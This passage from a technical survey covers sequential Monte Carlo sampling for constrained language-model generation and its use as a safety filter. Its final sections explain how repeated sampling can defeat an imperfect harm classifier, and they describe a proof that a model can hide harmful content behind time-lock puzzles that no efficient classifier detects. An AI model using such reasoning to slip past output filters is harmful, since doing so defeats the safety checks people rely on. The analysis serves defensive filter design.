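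For an imperfect twist, the error with N particles is at most 1/√N times the sum, over all steps, of the square root of the chi-square divergence at each step. If each divergence is at most 1/T², where T is the number of tokens, 100 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1 at any length. If each divergence is 1, the same guarantee requires about 410,000 particles for 64 tokens. The method also makes about η attempts per accepted token, and the user has to know a safe value of η in advance.

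Another modification leaves the steps unchanged but sometimes discards the whole run. At the end, the sampler returns its chosen text with probability proportional to its estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. This acceptance rule cancels the division by the random total weight. If the twist is within a constant factor of ψ* for every partial text, the error with this rule falls exponentially with N. The number of particles then has to grow only slightly faster than T, and in proportion to the logarithm of one over the permitted error.

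### The limit for methods that do not look ahead

All these samplers decide which partial texts to keep at step t from the scores available up to step t. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic, and they prove that every myopic method needs more particles as texts get longer, even when C_act is 2 and every twist is within a factor of e³ (about 20) of the truth. With fewer than about

log T / (4 log log T)

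particles, there are cases in which the output almost never contains texts that make up half of the target.

The proof uses delayed scores. Suppose the target prefers one of two tokens at each position, but the twist doesn't indicate which one until after the next token. With one particle, the sampler has to pick a token before the score is available. With two, it can keep one particle on each option until then. To counter this strategy, the construction fills the delay with smaller problems of the same kind. A sampler that keeps both options open then has too few particles on each to solve the smaller problems. For N particles, the construction nests the problems N deep.

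The limit is tiny, reaching two particles only for texts of about 200 billion tokens. The theorem holds only for sufficiently long texts, but it shows that no fixed number of particles works at every length. *EviTrack* (2026) reports a practical case in which the evidence that separates rival hypotheses arrives late. Adding particles to a standard particle filter did not bring its accuracy close to that of a method designed for such delays.

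The limit does not apply to samplers that look ahead with trial completions. *Sampling for Quality* proves that the extra error from estimating the future this way approaches zero as the number of completions grows.

### One-step errors and global errors

The number of particles a sampler needs also depends on how its twist errors combine along a text. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) compares two measures of error. The one-step Bellman error compares the twist of a partial text with the average twist of its one-token extensions. For ψ*, these two values would be equal. The error is at most ε if they never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The global Bellman error compares the twist with ψ*.

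Small one-step errors can compound into a large global error. If the twist at every prefix is 1% higher than the average twist of its one-token extensions, the twist at the start of a 1,000-token text is about 21,000 times too high. Conversely, a global error of ε_g limits the one-step error to a factor of (1 + ε_g)².

Zhu and Lu also assume that no single token changes the twist by more than a factor of L, up or down. They prove that the following numbers of particles guarantee an error of at most δ:

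- with one-step error ε: L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)
- with global error ε_g: L⁶ T (1 + ε_g)⁶ / (2δ)

For T = 64, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, these formulas give:

| Size of the error | If it is the one-step error | If it is the global error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| 1% | about 880,000 | about 21,700 |
| 10% | about 9 × 10¹⁹ | about 36,300 |

The exponential growth in the middle column is partly unavoidable. Zhu and Lu prove that any method that can only draw tokens from the base model and look up twists needs time at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case, even for an error of 1/3. For ε = 0.1, this expression is about 58 for 64 tokens and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. The time needed stays polynomial if the one-step error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, or slightly more slowly.

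The global bound avoids this growth because its assumptions rule out errors that build up in one direction. It also grows more slowly with T and 1/δ than the bound of Golowich and colleagues. However, it requires the twist to be accurate for every partial text, while theirs averages the error over texts from σ. The limit L also excludes hard constraints, because a twist that drops to zero changes by an infinite factor. Replacing zero with a small positive number would make L large, and L enters the formula to the sixth power.

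A twist network's training partly determines which error stays small. Zhu and Lu point out that soft Q-learning penalises one-step errors, while FUDGE fits the final result directly and so is closer to controlling the global error. Neither method guarantees a limit on the error for every partial text.

Measuring a twist's accuracy across many prompts can also be misleading, since the sampler only compares partial texts for the same prompt. *LatticeSMC* (2026) reports a learned twist that predicted future reward well over a mixed set of conditions but made resampling slightly worse. Much of its accuracy came from learning which conditions were easy, and this information cancels when all the particles share one condition. Estimating future reward from 16 completions per particle did improve the results.

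### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors add up when a sampler can only move forward. In the three-letter example, suppose the twist is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*, and exact otherwise. Guided decoding without weights then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The distance between its distribution and σ is about 0.19 over 100 letters and about 0.55 over 1,000.

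Their remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), lets the sampler delete tokens. It is a random walk over partial texts and generalises a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for counting and sampling problems. From a partial text x, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses among these moves, in proportion to their weights:

- append token v, with weight p(v | x) ψ(xv)
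- delete the last token, with weight ψ(x)

From the empty text, the walk can only append a token, and from a complete text it can only delete the last one. At any other text, a perfect twist gives deleting the same weight as all the ways of appending combined, so the walk is equally likely to go back or forward. With an imperfect twist, the walk tends to back out of partial texts that the twist overrated. In the two-branch example, the misleading twist gives deletion after A a weight of 0.5 and the only successful extensions a total weight of 0.01, so 98% of the walk's moves from A go back. From B, 95% of moves go forward.

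In the long run, the walk crosses from x to xv as often as from xv to x, at a rate proportional to p(xv) ψ(xv). A complete text has only one neighbour, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(x) φ(x), as the target requires. Wrong twists for partial texts therefore change how long the walk takes but not its target, as in an SMC sampler whose twists cancel.

Suppose the twist is always within a factor of 1 + ε_g of ψ*, and the exact potential is available for complete texts. After on the order of T² (1 + ε_g)⁴ log(1/δ) moves, the walk ends on a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_g)T), and the distribution of such texts is within δ of σ. Repeating the walk until it ends on a complete text takes about T³ moves in total, and a small modification reduces this to T². The twist error does not have to shrink as texts get longer.

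The guarantee is much weaker if the twist is accurate only on average under σ. In that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that most texts from σ are at most 48 T (1 + ε_g)²/δ times rarer in the output than under σ. For 64 tokens, average errors of a factor of two and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 120,000. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues bounds the total variation distance for SMC under the same assumption on the twist, provided C_act is also bounded.

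| Method | Twist error it tolerates | Growth with text length | Growth as the permitted error δ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMC (Golowich and colleagues) | Bounded on average under σ | T² particles | 1/δ² |
| SMC (Zhu and Lu) | Constant factor for every partial text | T particles | 1/δ |
| SMC with restarts | Constant factor for every partial text | Slightly more than T particles | log(1/δ) |
| Backtracking | Constant factor for every partial text | T² to T³ moves | log(1/δ) |

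The last row counts sequential moves, whereas SMC can extend all its particles at once and finishes a run in T rounds. The two approaches are otherwise closely related. Golowich and colleagues prove that the partial texts VGB visits have the same distribution as those in a version of SMC where each particle has a random number of descendants, independent of the other particles. VGB uses backtracking to explore the same kind of branches one at a time that this version of SMC explores in parallel.

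Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB mainly with guided decoding and with methods that choose among several candidate blocks. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB brought their lengths closer to the target than guided decoding did (an error of 69.8 against 92.2), but the two methods differed little on data types and the number of distinct outputs. Sentences written without the letter "e" were more coherent under VGB, according to another language model. Most of these gains required extra computation, and the experiments did not include SMC.

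The experiments also stopped the walk at the first complete text, which saves time but gives up the guarantee. In the two-branch example with the misleading twist and the second token deciding the outcome, guided decoding produces a text starting with B 1% of the time. A walk that stops at its first complete text does so 35% of the time, and a walk that runs long enough does so 91% of the time, which is the correct rate.

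### Testing the constants on a language model

Testing whether C_act and C_χ predict errors in practice requires knowing the target, but for most constraints nobody can sample from it. Golowich and colleagues avoid this with a task they call prompt switching. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another prompt. The potential is the probability of the text under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. The optimal twist is the same ratio for a partial text, so both the target and the twist are easy to compute.

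One experiment varied only the twist. Both prompts asked for the same short story, such as one about a dragon negotiating peace with the last human kingdom, so the base model already matched the target. Each of the 50 twists was deliberately wrong early in the text, where it favoured a different style, such as a news article, and became accurate towards the end. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the divergence of σₜ from πₜ halfway through the text had a correlation of 0.81 with the sampling error.

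Another experiment used perfect twists and 32 tokens, and varied the target prompt. The average KL divergence per token between the target and the base model predicted the error. In a third experiment, the error fell as the number of particles grew from 2 to 128, and SMC did better than both best-of-N and importance sampling without resampling.

These results support the theory's account of which cases are hard, but not its numerical predictions. Golowich and colleagues had to use KL divergences in place of both constants, because C_act was far too large to compute and estimates of the chi-square divergence were too noisy. They report that the chi-square divergences were much larger than any N they used, so the bound would have predicted nothing. Their error measure is also lenient. It compares the average log-probability of the output with that of the target under the two prompts, and two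 quite different distributions can have the same averages. They chose it partly because 32 particles were too few for the full distributions to be close.

### Better answers from a less accurate twist

On mathematics problems, the twist's accuracy no longer predicted the quality of the output. Golowich and colleagues used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and a process reward model with 7 billion parameters as the twist. The sampler resampled after blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME, so it called the reward model far less often. It also cut each block at the end of a line or sentence, because the reward model was unreliable on fragments. Longer blocks lower T in the bound, but they can raise C_act, since a whole block can differ from the base model far more than one token can.

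One study ran SMC and best-of-N 100 times each per problem, with 32 texts per run, and used the reward model to choose the final answer for both. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the great majority of MATH500 problems and on most AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. Its higher average in earlier studies therefore need not come from large gains on a few problems that hide losses on many others.

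Golowich and colleagues then made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter on ten of the MATH500 problems and measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen final particle. The theory predicts better sampling when πₜ is closer to σₜ, but a larger chi-square divergence between them often went with higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some of the correct ones, and that the divergence mainly penalises losing correct ones.

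Suppose there are two equally common ways to solve a problem, and every partial solution is already bound to succeed or fail. One twist keeps both methods in the right proportion but leaves half of the probability on failures, so half of its answers are wrong and its chi-square divergence is 1. Another removes all the failures but gives one method 99% of the probability and the other 1%, so all its answers are right but its divergence is about 24. The second twist is better for finding a solution. For measuring how often the model uses each method, or for getting varied solutions, it is better to use the first and filter out its failures.

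The N required therefore depends on the goal. Faithful sampling requires the particles to represent every common kind of text in σ in roughly the right proportion, which the large bounds above are meant to guarantee. Solving a problem requires only that one correct solution survives and that the scorer identifies it. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for this easier goal. For solutions of a fixed length, the number of continuations drawn from each partial solution only has to grow roughly in proportion to a token-level coverage constant similar to C_act. The best solution then very probably survives to the end, although the reward model can still score a wrong one higher. Golowich and colleagues list a similar theory for SMC, with a measure of success weaker than total variation distance, as an open problem.

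## Telling whether the sampler has worked

The theory cannot show that a particular run has worked, because the particle counts it requires are in the millions or depend on constants that nobody can measure for a real model. A developer has to judge from the sampler's output whether the returned texts resemble samples from σ, and the signs that are easiest to check are misleading.

### Even weights in a failed run

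Most samplers monitor the effective sample size (ESS). The ESS only compares particles with one another, so it doesn't account for texts that no particle reached. In the two-branch example with local masking, a text that starts with A has weight 0.01 and one that starts with B has weight 0.9. The table shows the possible outcomes for ten samples. The true Z is 0.099, and σ assigns 91% probability to texts that start with B.

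| Texts starting with B | Share of runs | ESS | Estimate of Z | Chance of returning B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 10 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.2 | 0.099 | 91% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.2 | 0.188 | 96% |
| 3 | 6% | 3.2 | 0.277 | 97% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 4.1 or more | 0.366 or more | 98% or more |

The runs that miss B have a perfect ESS. The runs with a single B text have the lowest ESS in the table, even though they estimate Z exactly and return B as often as they should. Rejecting runs with an ESS below 5 would keep every failed run and discard nearly all the others.

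As the number of samples N grows, ESS/N approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of σ from the proposal q. Fan and colleagues show that this limit is at most e^−L, where L = KL(σ‖q). In the example the limit is 12%, or 1.2 particles out of ten, which matches the ESS in the runs that drew B in the expected proportion. A low ESS is therefore a real warning, but a high ESS is reassuring only with separate evidence that q reaches every important kind of text.

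### Estimates that are usually too low

The sampler's estimate of Z is unbiased, but a single estimate can be poor, and the distribution of estimates becomes more skewed as the constraint gets rarer. Suppose one text in 10,000 from the base model satisfies a hard constraint, so Z is 0.0001, and each run draws 100 texts. About 99% of runs estimate Z as zero, and about 1% estimate it as 0.01, a hundred times too high. These estimates average to the correct value, but none of them is close to it.

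Large overestimates are rare. The estimate is never negative and averages Z, so the probability that it reaches c times Z is at most 1/c (Markov's inequality). If a single run gives an estimate of 0.02, we can be 95% confident that Z is at least 0.001. A comparable limit exists for underestimates in simple cases. For example, if none of 100 texts drawn from the base model pass, we can be 95% confident that Z is below about 3%. No such limit holds in general for other proposals, because a text that q almost never draws can have an enormous weight.

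Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, measured how bad this can get. They converted a model's distribution over tokens or bytes into one over other units, such as words. The probability that a text in the new units begins in a certain way is then a normalising constant, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the original strings whose converted form begins that way. They could compute this constant exactly for a very simple model, in which each byte depends only on the previous one.

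On ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, two unbiased SMC samplers had a relative error close to 1 even with thousands of particles. An estimator that always returned zero would have a relative error of 1. With 2,000 particles, the standard deviation between runs of the estimate's natural logarithm was 7.9 for one sampler and 9.8 for the other, so separate runs typically differed by factors of thousands. The measured error probably understates the true one. Because the samplers are unbiased, if nearly every run gives an estimate that is far too low, a few must give estimates that are far too high, and the experiment may not have included any of those runs. A method that extends each partial string in every allowed way and then samples a set of distinct strings to keep reduced the relative error to 0.17.

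To combine runs, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues average the estimates, counting failed runs as zero, and then take the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead gives too low a result, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For ten masked samples in the two-branch example, the logarithm of the estimate averages −2.91, while log Z is −2.31.

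### Bounding Z from both sides

That downward error has a use, since it makes the average logarithm a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues pair it with an upper bound, which they obtain by planting one exact sample from σ in the run. A seeded run works as follows:

1. Draw a complete text from σ and assign it to one of the N places.
2. At each step, extend the other N − 1 particles with tokens from q, and the seeded particle with the next token of its own text.
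3. At each resampling, keep one copy of the seeded text so far. Fill the other N − 1 places by ordinary resampling, which may copy the seeded text again.

The sampler then estimates Z from the weights as usual, giving Ẑ. In seeded runs, the average of log Ẑ is at least log Z.

The proof compares how often the same run occurs with and without seeding. Take importance sampling, which has no resampling. An ordinary run draws texts x₁…x_N and returns x_k with probability

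q(x₁) × … × q(x_N) × w(x_k) / (N Ẑ).

A seeded run puts x_k in place k with probability σ(x_k)/N and draws the other texts from q, while an ordinary run draws every text from q. Summing the seeded probability over k, dividing by the ordinary probability of the same texts, and substituting w(x_k) = Z σ(x_k)/q(x_k) gives Ẑ/Z. Runs whose estimate Ẑ is twice Z are therefore twice as common among seeded runs as among ordinary ones. The same ratio holds for SMC with resampling.

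By the definition of KL divergence, it follows that

- log Z − (average of log Ẑ in ordinary runs) = KL(ordinary runs‖seeded runs)
- (average of log Ẑ in seeded runs) − log Z = KL(seeded runs‖ordinary runs).

Both bounds hold because neither divergence can be negative. The unknown Z cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the gap between them is the sum of the divergences. These divergences compare entire runs, including all the discarded particles. Comparing only the returned text of an ordinary run with the planted text of a seeded run cannot increase them. Since the planted text follows σ, the gap is at least KL(output‖σ) + KL(σ‖output), so a small gap proves that the sampler's output is close to the target in both directions.

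With ten masked samples in the two-branch example, the averages are −2.91 and −1.93, a gap of about 0.98. The true sum of the two divergences is 0.57. With 100 samples, the gap shrinks to about 0.08.

Seeding can expose a failure that ordinary runs almost never reveal. Suppose σ is split evenly between two kinds of text, and q draws the second kind once in 10,000 samples. Nearly every ordinary run of ten samples has equal weights, an ESS of 10 and an estimate of half the true Z. Repeating the run or increasing N to 100 usually gives the same estimate. But half of all exact samples are of the second kind, and seeding a run with one raises the estimate by a factor of about 1,000. The gap between the bounds is therefore about 3.4.

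Once the bounds on log Z are tight, we can also use its value to test other methods. The divergence KL(q‖σ) equals log Z plus the average of log(q(x)/(p(x) φ(x))) over texts from q. With exact samples from σ, we can estimate KL(σ‖q) in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues recommend KL(σ‖q) for finding kinds of text that a fine-tuned model has stopped producing.

### Where exact samples come from

Rejection sampling provides exact samples if the developer has enough compute to run it. Even hundreds of thousands of attempts, as with the toxic stories above the 99% threshold, may be acceptable for testing a sampler once before using it many times.

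For infilling, the base model's own texts supply exact samples, as they did for training. However, each sample belongs to an ending that the model happened to write, so the test measures average performance over such endings and doesn't show how well the sampler handles an unusual ending chosen by a user. Using the model's own texts also gives no advantage for a single rare property, because it requires generating texts until one has the property, which is rejection sampling again.

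Exact samples are impractical to obtain for some targets. Zhao and colleagues had none for the classifier's probability raised to the tenth power, so they could not compute the upper bound for that target.

A seeded run needs only one exact sample, but the upper bound holds only on average over such samples. In the masked example, one exact sample in 11 starts with A. Runs seeded with such a sample have an average log estimate of −3.03, which is below log Z and so not an upper bound. Avoiding this requires several independent samples. Seeding with texts from the sampler under test would be worse. If the sampler never produces some part of σ, the seeds will miss it too, and the gap will look small despite the omission.

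### When the bounds are loose

Golowich and colleagues chose a different measure for their experiments. They object that the gap is only an upper bound on the divergence, may be much larger than the divergence itself, and applies only to SMC.

The limit can be loose because it includes variation that never affects the returned text. Suppose a sampler draws ten texts from the base model in the two-branch example, returns one that passes, and starts again if none does. Its output is an exact sample from σ, but the gap between seeded and successful ordinary runs is 0.20, because the number of passing texts varies between runs and the estimates vary with it. A gap near zero is therefore strong evidence that a sampler works, but a wide gap does not show whether the sampler is slightly wrong or useless.

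Hard constraints can also make the lower bound minus infinity. This happens if an ordinary run can end with no passing text, because its estimate is then zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Loula and colleagues note that the KL divergence can be infinite in this setting. Averaging the estimates over groups of runs before taking logarithms makes a zero less likely, but the bound then applies to a larger sampler that pools each group.

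### Checks that need no exact samples

Loula and colleagues ranked their methods by the lower bound alone. The average of log Ẑ is at most log Z − KL(output‖σ), and because log Z differs between problems, the averages are comparable only within one problem. They also can't be used to work out the absolute error unless log Z is known. In the masked example, going from one sample to ten raises the average from −4.16 to −2.91, but a reader who saw only these two figures couldn't tell that the second is still 0.60 below log Z.

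This check also barely penalises a sampler for missing part of the target. In the example with two kinds of text, missing half the target lowers the average by only 0.69, so a sampler that covers both halves but has more variable weights could score worse.

Golowich and colleagues used a more lenient comparison of log-probabilities in their prompt-switching experiments. It works for any sampling method and needs relatively few outputs, but it requires the corresponding average log-probabilities under the target distribution.

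Repeated runs reveal instability if some of them reach texts that the others miss. Twenty runs of ten samples make 200 draws. If q draws an important kind of text once in 10,000 draws, there is a 98% chance that all 200 miss it and the runs agree on a wrong answer.

If a method has no randomness, agreement between repeated runs is no evidence that its answer is accurate. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared their sampler with an earlier one that always keeps the partial strings with the largest weights and drops the rest. The earlier sampler returns the same value every time, yet on one paragraph where they knew the exact answer, its relative error ranged from 0.48 to 1.0, depending on how much it dropped. With GPT-2 as the model, its estimates for some paragraphs were up to about 2,200 times lower than the unbiased estimates.

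No exact answers exist for GPT-2 on these paragraphs, so the estimates were checked by increasing the number of particles until they levelled off and by comparing two unbiased methods. On a single paragraph, the two methods agreed to within a factor of 1.6. On all ten together, the better SMC baseline was still about 110 times below the level the other method had reached. Agreement between samplers that explore differently is better evidence than a plateau in one of them, because an estimate can level off at the wrong value. In the example with two kinds of text, it stays at half of Z until N is in the thousands.

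### Error bars for rare events

A useful estimate of a rare probability should come with an error bar that contains the true value about as often as stated. Fan and colleagues, in molecular simulations published at the end of October 2026, tested a model of a material in which a droplet of an unfavoured phase occasionally forms. They estimated 60 rare probabilities, some as low as 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and compared them with separate reference values. Depending on the training run, 56 to 58 of the estimates were within two standard errors of the reference. Well-calibrated error bars would give about 57. With an established simulation method and the same total computation, 48 estimates were that close.

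For a small peptide, the event was a change of shape with a probability of about one in a billion. The estimate was the average of eight independent runs of 512 particles, and its standard error came from the spread between runs. Particles within one run share ancestors, so treating them as independent would understate the error. Even with eight runs, the variance was uncertain by a factor of about two.

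Their weaker samplers show how an error bar can be too small. Without resampling, 4,096 simulated paths had an ESS between 4 and 15, and the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5. Fan and colleagues warn that the estimated variance is too small when the ESS is this low. A sampler that kept the learned twist but used the unguided simulation as its proposal returned zero in 46 of 64 runs. At that rate, all eight runs for a query would return zero about 7% of the time, giving an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero.

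Tuning the sampler can also bias its estimates. The proof of unbiasedness requires twists that do not depend on the particles in the run, so Fan and colleagues adjusted theirs on pilot runs with different starting points. Stopping as soon as the standard error looks small enough also introduces a slight bias, because runs that miss the rare paths can look precise.

On the peptide, the trained classifier alone had an average error of about 7%, compared with 14% for the full sampler. But the classifier's estimates have no error bars, and a user without a reference value would not know whether to trust them.

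The reference values for the peptide came from reversed simulations, which have no general equivalent for text. A developer therefore has to check a language model's calibration on cases where Z or exact samples are available, such as a looser threshold on the same classifier. Good calibration on those cases is encouraging, but the stricter constraint may depend on kinds of text that the looser one hardly tests.

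## What this means for filtering unsafe outputs

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write only safe text and has a classifier that flags unsafe text. Setting φ to 1 for texts that the classifier accepts and to 0 for texts that it flags makes σ the base model conditioned on acceptance. An SMC sampler for σ would then be a filter that does more than refuse. When the model's likeliest answer is dangerous, the sampler would return a safe answer that the model could also have written. For this to work, four things have to be true:

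- The classifier tells safe texts from unsafe ones.
- The proposal writes safe texts often enough for the sampler to find them.
- The sampler's output is close to σ.
- Texts drawn from σ are useful as well as safe.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

If 99% of the base model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and a classifier misses 2% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, a perfect sampler for σ would return a harmful answer about 68% of the time. Out of 10,000 answers, the classifier would accept 198 of the 9,900 harmful ones and 95 of the 100 safe ones, so 198 of the 293 accepted answers would be harmful.

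A much simpler filter does better on this prompt. If the system writes one answer and refuses when the classifier flags it, only 2% of requests get a harmful answer. Each further attempt adds another chance that the classifier will miss a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of requests that end with a harmful answer, with the same classifier throughout.

| Harmful share of the base model's answers | One attempt, then refuse | Up to 32 attempts, then refuse | Perfect sampler for σ |
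|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 41.5 | 67.6 |

On ordinary prompts, persistence costs almost nothing. On the worst prompts, it defeats the filter.

These figures assume that the classifier misses 2% of the harmful answers to every prompt. If it instead misses every harmful answer on 2% of topics and none on the rest, the sampler returns harmful answers on those topics and safe ones elsewhere, so the average rate of harmful answers stays near 2% even with more attempts. A developer therefore needs to know how the classifier's errors cluster, which an average error rate doesn't show.

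Drawing more samples can't correct the classifier's errors. When 1% of answers are safe, the coverage coefficient that Huang and colleagues use is 100, and this classifier's mean squared error is about 0.02. With these values, their bound implies that, in the worst case, any method of choosing among the model's answers loses at least 0.36 in true safety, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A good response to this problem is to use the sampler's estimate of Z as a warning. On average, the classifier accepts about one of 32 independent answers to the dangerous prompt, compared with about 30 of 32 for a prompt with 1% harmful answers. A rule that refuses whenever the estimate of Z is below 0.5 would catch nearly all the dangerous cases. SMC's estimates of Z are usually too low, which here means an unnecessary refusal, and they can reach 0.5 in at most 6% of runs when the true value is 0.029. But the rule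 refuses the same prompts where steering was supposed to improve on refusal.

### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that in some cases no usable classifier exists. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that anyone can open, but only after a long computation that nobody can shorten. They start from any harmless model and build a second one that picks its words using the bits of such a puzzle in place of random numbers. Because the bits look random, no efficient test can distinguish the two models' texts, even if it runs for longer than the model. They define harm by the content of the hidden message. Any φ that a developer could compute would therefore accept the harmful model's texts about as often as the harmless model's.

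Ball and colleagues concede that models built in this way are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They also describe a more ordinary case, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. Both a reader and a classifier might miss the harm in such a plan.

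The theorem doesn't carry over directly to SMC because it requires the second model to control the random choices that determine its words. An SMC sampler makes those choices itself, from probabilities it can inspect. The business plan is the more serious problem for a sampler because its harm lies in consequences the text doesn't state. Drawing more plans from the same model and scoring them with the same classifier would not reveal those consequences.

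### When safe answers are rare

Now suppose the classifier is perfect but only 1% of the base model's answers are safe. Then 32 independent samples contain no safe answer 72% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. SMC needs fewer if its twist can detect a dangerous answer early, while some particles are still safe. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, those tokens often determine whether the model refuses or complies, and a particle that starts to comply may have almost no safe continuations left.

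A developer can make safe outputs more likely instead of searching harder for them. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) does this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, by inserting a short phrase into the first few steps of the reasoning. The method chooses the phrase by generating trial continuations after each candidate and estimating how often they are safe. The experiments used "Wait, think safely". Phrases that didn't mention safety, such as "Wait, think again", rarely redirected harmful reasoning.

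If such a phrase raised the share of safe answers from 1% to 20%, the chance that 32 samples contain no safe answer would fall from 72% to less than 0.1%. Of the answers that the imperfect classifier described above accepts, the share that are harmful would also fall, from 68% to 8%.

But this second benefit disappears if the sampler corrects for the phrase, because a correctly weighted sampler would draw from σ again, and 68% of σ is harmful. The correction would preserve the base model's odds in favour of the harmful answers that the classifier missed. A safety filter should therefore leave out the correction and treat the steered model as its new base model.

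### Hard filters and soft rewards

With a hard potential, a final check on the complete text blocks everything the classifier flags, even if the twist is badly wrong or there are too few particles. If a run fails, it returns no text and the system refuses.

If a twist skews which accepted texts the sampler favors, a final check doesn't correct this. Suppose 1% of accepted texts are harmful ones that the classifier missed, and the twist makes the sampler 50 times as likely to keep them as harmless ones. Without a correction in the final weights, about a third of the output is harmful.

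A soft potential such as exp(β r) never gives a text zero weight, so the sampler always returns something, even if it is harmful. Suppose r is 1 for safe texts and 0 for harmful ones, 1% of the base model's answers are safe, and β = 5. A perfect sampler for the soft target returns a harmful answer 40% of the time. Soft best-of-32 does so 77% of the time, mostly because 72% of its runs contain no safe answer. Raising β to about 9.2 would lower the perfect sampler's rate of harmful answers to 1%, but best-of-32 runs without a safe answer would still return a harmful one.

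Some methods set a limit on harm but still use a soft target. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give each text a helpfulness score r and a harm score c, and steer with the combined score r − λc. They choose the penalty λ so that the average harm score under the soft target equals a set limit. Raising λ never raises that average, so binary search finds the right value.

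The budget applies to the average over all prompts and answers. If a harmful text counts as 1 and any other text as 0, a budget of 0.01 allows the system to answer one prompt in a hundred harmfully every time. The calibration also relies on a limited number of ordinary samples for each prompt, and if none of them is safe, it cannot estimate what steering would achieve. Chittepu and colleagues call the result a soft constraint. They claim the exact interpretation only for methods that score complete texts, and describe it as a heuristic for methods that steer token by token. In their tests, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged, and came close to models fine-tuned for the purpose.

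### A threshold on the expected safety

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the chance that the text will end up safe, which is the optimal twist for a hard safety constraint. At every step, their method samples a token from the base model and accepts it only if this estimate is at least a threshold c. With c just above zero, this would be locally constrained decoding. A higher c also blocks tokens after which a safe ending is possible but unlikely.

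If the estimates were exact, every finished text would be safe for any threshold c between 0 and 1, because a complete text has a value of either 0 or 1. But the texts would not follow σ. In the two-branch example, 9% of texts start with A under σ. With a threshold of 0.005, 90% do, and with a threshold of 0.5, none do.

The main purpose of the threshold is to leave safe answers alone. Einbinder and colleagues bound the probability that the rule interferes with an answer that would have turned out safe. For a prompt with probability P of a safe answer, the bound is

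c/(1 − c) × (1 − P)/P.

The bound comes from tracking the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, along answers that end safely, where V is the estimated chance of a safe ending. These odds start at (1 − P)/P and on average stay there. A nonnegative quantity that stays constant on average has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. The rule interferes only if the odds rise above (1 − c)/c, so the probability that it interferes with a safe answer is at most (1 − P)/P divided by (1 − c)/c.

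If 90% of answers are safe, a threshold c of 0.1 interferes with at most 1.2% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.5 with at most 11%. If only 1% are safe, c has to be about 0.001 to keep the bound near 10%. The bound requires exact values, so in practice the method sets c using a separate collection of safe answers. In the experiments, the rate of unnecessary interference stayed close to the chosen level.

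Einbinder and colleagues also tested how well the threshold withstands errors by adding random noise to the estimates at every token. They compared their method with controlled decoding based on the same estimates. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers on three public collections of prompts. "Noise" marks results where the added noise had a standard deviation twice that of the estimates.

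| Prompts | Base model | Threshold | Threshold, noise | Controlled decoding | Controlled decoding, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The threshold method did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across all noise levels. But it ran with settings that allowed it to interfere with 45%, 85% and 65% of safe answers on the three collections. The noise was also independent at each token, so much of it may have cancelled over a long answer. The errors of a classifier that consistently overlooks one kind of harm would not cancel this way, because it makes the same mistake at every token. The language model that judged the results also provided the training labels, so the experiment could not reveal the judge's own mistakes.

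In practice, the method draws a limited number of candidates for each token. If all of them fall below the threshold, it uses the one with the highest estimate. The threshold therefore works as a hard constraint only when at least one candidate meets it, and otherwise as a soft reward. To be a hard filter, the method would have to stop and refuse when no candidate meets the threshold.

### What "almost surely safe" assumes

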